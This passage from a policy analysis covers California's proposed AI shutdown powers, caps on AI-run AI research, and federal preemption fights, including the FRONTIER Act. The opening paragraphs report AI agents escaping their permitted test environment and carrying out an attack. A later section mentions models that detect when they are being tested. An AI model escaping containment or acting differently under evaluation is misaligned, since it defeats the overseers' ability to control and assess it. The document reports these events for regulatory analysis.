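The July attack would have ended before the state could stop it. Hugging Face recorded the agents' activity from July 9 to July 13, and OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. A 48-hour reporting deadline would not have helped if it began only when the developer discovered the incident. A company with poor monitoring would discover incidents later and so report them later.

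The September episode went faster. OpenAI noticed the escape within minutes, and people took two hours to intervene. A state official would be very unlikely to learn of the problem, check the evidence, contact the developer and issue an order in less than two hours. The best remedy would have been a rule that a training run stops automatically when an agent leaves its permitted environment. The state could put such a rule in its minimum standards and have evaluators check that the stop works.

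The commentary in CalMatters argues that California should also regulate "delegated authority," the permissions that people give an AI system to act without asking about each step. An agent that needs permission to use a password or open an outside connection has fewer ways to do damage. Such limits would reduce the need for shutdown orders, but California would still need the orders because the limits can fail, as OpenAI's test environment did.

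A shutdown power makes more sense for dangers that last for days. For example, a developer might refuse to believe a warning or keep running a profitable model while it looked for a fix, or attackers might be using a public model in a growing campaign. An evaluator working inside the company could tell the state about the problem while managers were still discussing it. The threat of an order could also persuade a reluctant company to stop on its own, which would be faster than any legal procedure.

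Some situations also fall between an emergency and an ordinary violation. After the July attack, OpenAI could say that it had contained the incident and was repairing its test environments, so an emergency order might no longer have been available, even though another escape followed in September. A court order allowing further testing only after an evaluator confirmed the repairs would have suited that situation better, and the plan's rules on proving compliance could make such an order easier to obtain.

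### Limits on AI-run AI development

The most novel recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input and the successor does the same. AI already does much of the work at the leading labs. The fear is that progress could become too fast for people to test each new model or notice that they had lost control.

Developers would report quarterly how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable, but the report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." *Newsom*, a campaign website by AI Special Session, quotes that sentence and argues that the legislature should impose the cap now, because it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

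Their argument about timing is good. A report covering January to March would reach officials in April at the earliest, and they would then need to study it, choose a limit and probably defend it in court. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks that AI models can handle grows by nearly 80 percent in three months. Wiblin cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement could become possible by the summer of 2027 and make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. That forecast is highly uncertain, but waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of a cap.

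The state doesn't know what number to choose for an immediate cap because it has no reports yet on how much computing power the companies use for this work. It also has no definition of AI research. If an AI agent repairs a fault in software that helps train models, a company could call this AI research or ordinary engineering, and a cap would give it a strong reason to call it engineering. A strict cap could also slow safety research, since AI systems do some of that too.

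Another weakness of a cap on the share of computing power is that the amount allowed for AI-run research would grow as a developer added chips. Under a 20 percent cap, a developer with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for this research, and could use 40,000 if it doubled its chips. A fixed limit on the amount of computing power would prevent this, though officials would have to revise it as chips improved.

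As a compromise, the legislature could freeze each company's AI-run research at its current level until the first reports came in. A freeze would burden developers less than an immediate cut and would stop the fastest growth while the state worked out what it was regulating. Companies would have an incentive to overstate their current level, so an evaluator would need to check it.

### The position in December 2026

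On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. He was confident the next administration would finish the work but thought it would take "five, six months" longer, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*.

Newsom's deadline is almost impossible to meet under the legislative calendar. The last legislature's term ended on November 30, and its unfinished bills expired. The new legislature meets for about two hours on December 7 to organize, then breaks until January 4, the day Xavier Becerra becomes governor. Newsom could call a special session, but the legislative expert Chris Micheli considered that unlikely in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session*.

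On December 1 Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week. It would let agencies start administrative work on AI laws he expected to pass in the next few months, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Agencies could use the time to hire staff or draft standards, but an executive order can't create the shutdown power. Newsom also said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

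Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on." In November he promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority." Wiblin noticed that this list left out the cap on AI-run research. Becerra may still support a cap, but it looks like the part of the plan most likely to be dropped in negotiations.

How the legislature passes a bill will determine when it takes effect. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency law would take effect as soon as the governor signed it but would need two-thirds of both houses. Democrats have that many seats, though a few reluctant members could demand a weaker bill. A bill passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. If Becerra called the session in January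 and it finished by the end of February, California could have a shutdown power by the end of May.

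## Federal limits on what a state regulator can do

Congress could override a California shutdown power, or almost any other state power over AI developers, by passing a law, because the Constitution places valid federal statutes above state law. A federal statute can say expressly that it overrides state rules. Even if it doesn't, it overrides a state rule if nobody could obey both, or if the state rule would obstruct Congress's purpose.

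A president can use an executive order to direct federal officials, but the order can displace state law only under authority that Congress has already granted. Congress has passed no statute that stops states from regulating frontier AI, so for now the main federal limits on a state regulator come from the Constitution.

### The December 2025 order

Supporters of preemption first tried to get it through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed.

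President Trump then acted without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order he signed on December 11, gave federal officials these main jobs:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force that would do nothing but challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them.
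- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.
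- White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

None of this repealed a state law. The task force still has to persuade a judge, and the order limits the broadband condition to what federal law allows. The FCC's standard would largely overlap with the three states' disclosure rules, but the FCC regulates communications networks and would have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models.

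In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A court could still find that a particular state law conflicts with the federal ban on deception. But SB 53 would probably not be preempted even then, because it doesn't require a model to answer in a particular way.

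The administration has had more success with political pressure. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable." The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

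### The September 2026 Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

The companies promised four layers of oversight. They would monitor their models and keep them from hacking into other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed. The government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On December 3 the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, Reuters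 reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The Accord has no effect on state law, since a voluntary promise to the president isn't a statute. It could help the states. If a company falsely tells the public that it has hired an independent auditor, a state attorney general could sue for deception. Auditors who start work this winter will also gain experience before the first Illinois audits in 2028. The risk for the states is political, because companies can now argue that a compulsory state audit would duplicate one they already have.

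### What the FRONTIER Act would do

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative proposals. In the four-page document, it asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens," according to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. The proposals created no legal duties, Holland & Knight (2026) noted.

Two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, then wrote a more detailed plan. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.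 The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, covers catastrophic risk. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill defines auditing to include any requirement that a developer get approval before training or releasing a model. The ban would have no expiry date.

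The word "new" is ambiguous. A developer could read it as covering every state duty that goes beyond the federal act, while a state could argue that a duty already in force isn't new. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the section is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the sponsors evidently meant it to cover existing laws.

Under the bill, states could still apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, such as the consumer protection and nuisance laws that California is using against OpenAI. Section 9 doesn't mention state shutdown orders. Read literally, it would let California shut down a model but not let it require the developer to report an accident. A developer would argue that a state order obstructs the bill's own emergency system, under which the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent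 catastrophic risk. The bill makes that system the only way for federal officials to suspend a model but doesn't address state officials, so a court would have to decide.

In return, the federal rules would be stronger than the state laws they replaced. The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their safety measures were adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor checks only whether a developer kept its promises. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so a developer that broke its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. States would lose the power to write rules on these subjects, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and to sue over violations that the federal government was not already suing about.

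Timing is a weakness of the bill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that if Congress displaces state laws before federal tests and assessors exist, neither may be in place for a time. Section 9 has no delayed start date, while the duty to hire a verification organization would begin a year after the government licensed the first one with room for clients. Congress could avoid most of the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

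The bill's prospects changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. On November 19 Trahan outlined a version with "floor preemption," which would displace weaker state laws and let more protective ones stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective. A shorter deadline for reporting incidents is plainly more protective, but delaying a model that is useful for repairing software flaws might make a state's residents safer or less safe.

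H.R. 9925 will expire when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, unless the current Congress passes it first. After that, Democrats can block a bill that forbids stricter state laws, and Trump can veto one that protects them. Democrats will hold only 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Unless the two sides make a bargain, Congress will probably leave the state laws in place.

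### Lawsuits so far

The Justice Department announced its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026). Neither the task force nor any company appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

The Justice Department's best-known case concerned Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which required developers to take reasonable care that their systems didn't discriminate in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the department joined two weeks later, claiming that the law itself encouraged discrimination (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, 2026). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The suit may have hastened the change, but a state working group had already proposed an amendment in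 March.

xAI has also sued over a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend that law while the case continued. The suits are useful mainly as a guide to the arguments that a developer would make against a frontier AI regulator.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce even when Congress has not legislated. A law that favors local companies over out-of-state ones is usually invalid. The frontier AI laws don't do that, so a challenger would have to rely on their effects outside the state.

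The leading case is National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), in which the pork industry challenged a California law. Voters had approved the law in 2018, banning the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in cramped pens. Nearly all pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the law mainly changed farms outside California. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the industry's challenge, and the justices unanimously rejected the argument that a state law is generally invalid because it changes how people do business elsewhere.

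The producers also relied on Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), under which courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. They lost this argument 5 to 4, but the majority couldn't agree on a reason. Some justices thought the burden was too small, and others thought judges had no way to weigh a company's costs against a moral objection to cruelty. Most of the Court still accepted that judges could sometimes weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, so AI developers can also use this argument.

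A claim that a state is unduly burdening interstate commerce would be weak against a disclosure rule, because a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a document. An audit costs more, but the same report can satisfy several states. A rule requiring approval before a company offers a model to Californians would resemble California's pork law, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2023, since the company could sell the model elsewhere while it waited. A rule that forbade training in a Texas data center without California's permission would be much harder to defend, because it would directly control work in another state.

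Where the developer is based therefore matters. xAI complained that Colorado was regulating a company based in Palo Alto, California, with no Colorado offices, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). xAI could hardly make the same complaint about California. If California ordered a San Francisco company to stop a training run, it would be acting against people within its borders, even if some of the computers were elsewhere. A New York order against a Californian developer would be most likely to survive a legal challenge if it only required the developer to stop serving New Yorkers, though the model would keep running everywhere else.

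### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak. Courts are fairly lenient when the government makes a company disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own product, such as the ingredients in food, but much stricter when the government makes a company express an opinion.

In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state probably could not require social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The same year, it blocked the state from requiring websites to assess whether their content might harm children. The second ruling could support a challenge to SB 53, which requires developers to assess and describe catastrophic risks.

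California can reasonably answer that whether a model took over a simulated network is a fact about a product, and that how a company guards its weights has little to do with politics. The state's position would be weaker if it made a developer publish an opinion about how much risk society should accept. A rule that requires tests, dates and scores would be easier to enforce and to defend in court than one that requires a general discussion of danger. Audits raise less difficulty as long as the auditor mostly checks facts.

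Requiring approval before release raises a more serious objection, because courts are especially hostile to rules that make people get official permission before they publish. A developer that wanted to post a model's weights online could argue that weights are speech, as some judges have said of computer code. The state would reply that it was regulating what the software can do rather than the ideas it expresses. The law here is unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

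A developer could make a similar argument against a shutdown order, but preventing mass deaths is about as strong a justification as a government can have. Stopping one internal training run would also interfere with much less speech than closing a public chatbot. Due process also limits shutdown orders, but it mainly affects how quickly the developer gets a hearing.

| State power | Commerce objection | Speech objection | July text of the FRONTIER Act |
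|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Weak | Weak for facts, stronger for opinions about risk | Bars new state duties |
| Outside audits | Weak while one audit can serve several states | Mostly weak | Bars new state duties |
| Approval before release | Moderate for sales in the state, strong for training elsewhere | Serious for published weights, unsettled for chatbots | Bars new state duties |
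| Emergency shutdown | Weak against a local developer, stronger against a distant one | Unsettled, but the state has a strong justification | Doesn't mention state orders |

### California's approval of new cars

California already runs a large system for approving new cars' emissions before sale. An automaker groups cars with similar engines and pollution controls, tests a representative vehicle from each group, and sends the results to the California Air Resources Board. It can sell the cars as new in California only after the board certifies them.

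The Clean Air Act generally forbids states to set emission standards for new cars or require approval before sale. Congress let California apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver because the state had rules before the federal government did. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California arbitrarily judged its standards to be at least as protective overall as the federal ones, that the state doesn't need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions," or that the standards are inconsistent with the act's requirements, for instance by giving manufacturers too little time to comply. Other states may adopt California's standards but can't write their own, so automakers never face more than two sets of standards.

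The Volkswagen scandal is good evidence that a state can do this work well. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that some of the company's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. California's engineers ran further tests and rejected Volkswagen's explanations. In September 2015, after the state and the EPA threatened to withhold approval of the next year's diesels, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. California had the staff to investigate, and its power to refuse approval gave Volkswagen a reason to confess. AI evaluators now have a similar problem with models that can detect when they are being tested.

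But in 2025 Congress canceled three of California's waivers. They covered California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, its requirement that truck makers sell a growing share of zero-emission trucks, and its stricter limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn recent federal rules, even though the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the act didn't apply to the waivers. Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

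A state AI regulator doesn't need a federal waiver today, because no federal law forbids states from approving AI models. If Congress passes such a law, a waiver would let California keep stricter standards and let other states copy them, without creating fifty different sets. But a new majority in Washington could cancel the standards after developers and officials had spent years preparing for them.

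### The patchwork argument

Critics of state regulation say companies will face a patchwork of conflicting rules. For example, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said in December 2026 that some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that such conflicts burden small businesses most.

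The frontier AI laws have not produced that kind of conflict. The laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds, require developers to publish a safety framework, and define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. Where they differ, a developer can usually follow the stricter rule, for instance by reporting an incident to California as quickly as New York requires. The audit that Illinois requires doesn't break any rule in the other two states. The laws also mostly exempt small businesses.

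Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to this by helping shape the New York and Illinois laws, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). He argued that matching state laws could create a national standard before Congress acted. It is therefore hard to argue that these three laws are an unworkable patchwork, though a developer must file more paperwork and could be fined separately in each state for the same broken promise.

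Schruers's trade group estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it is weak evidence about three laws that mainly affect fewer than ten companies.

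The patchwork argument would carry more weight if states adopted stronger powers. If three states each had to approve a model and used different tests, a national release would have to wait for the slowest. California's November recommendations would already make its rules differ more from those of the other two states, because developers would have to use evaluators licensed by California. States could limit the problem by accepting each other's tests, but nothing obliges them to.

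National security is a better argument for federal control. Federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state office will rarely see, and only the federal government can negotiate with China. These advantages matter a great deal for deciding how much help with a pathogen is too dangerous, but very little for checking whether a developer ran a test it had promised. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, said at the December debate that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

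Opponents also object that one state could end up setting AI rules for the whole country. Developers usually build one model for everyone, so a Californian safety standard would affect Texans, who can't vote there. The objection is fair, and it applies more to standards and approvals than to disclosure. But Texans are represented in Congress, which can override California whenever it agrees on a replacement. Until it does, preemption would leave Texans with no rules on these subjects rather than with rules they had chosen. California also has the most direct access to the source of the danger, since several of the companies train and test their models from offices there.

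Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for this. Its audit section closely follows the Illinois law, including the restrictions on note-taking, and its registration rules resemble New York's, though its daily fine is ten times as high. But so far Congress has been able to learn only from the wording of these laws, because New York's is not yet in force and nobody has carried out an audit under the Illinois law.
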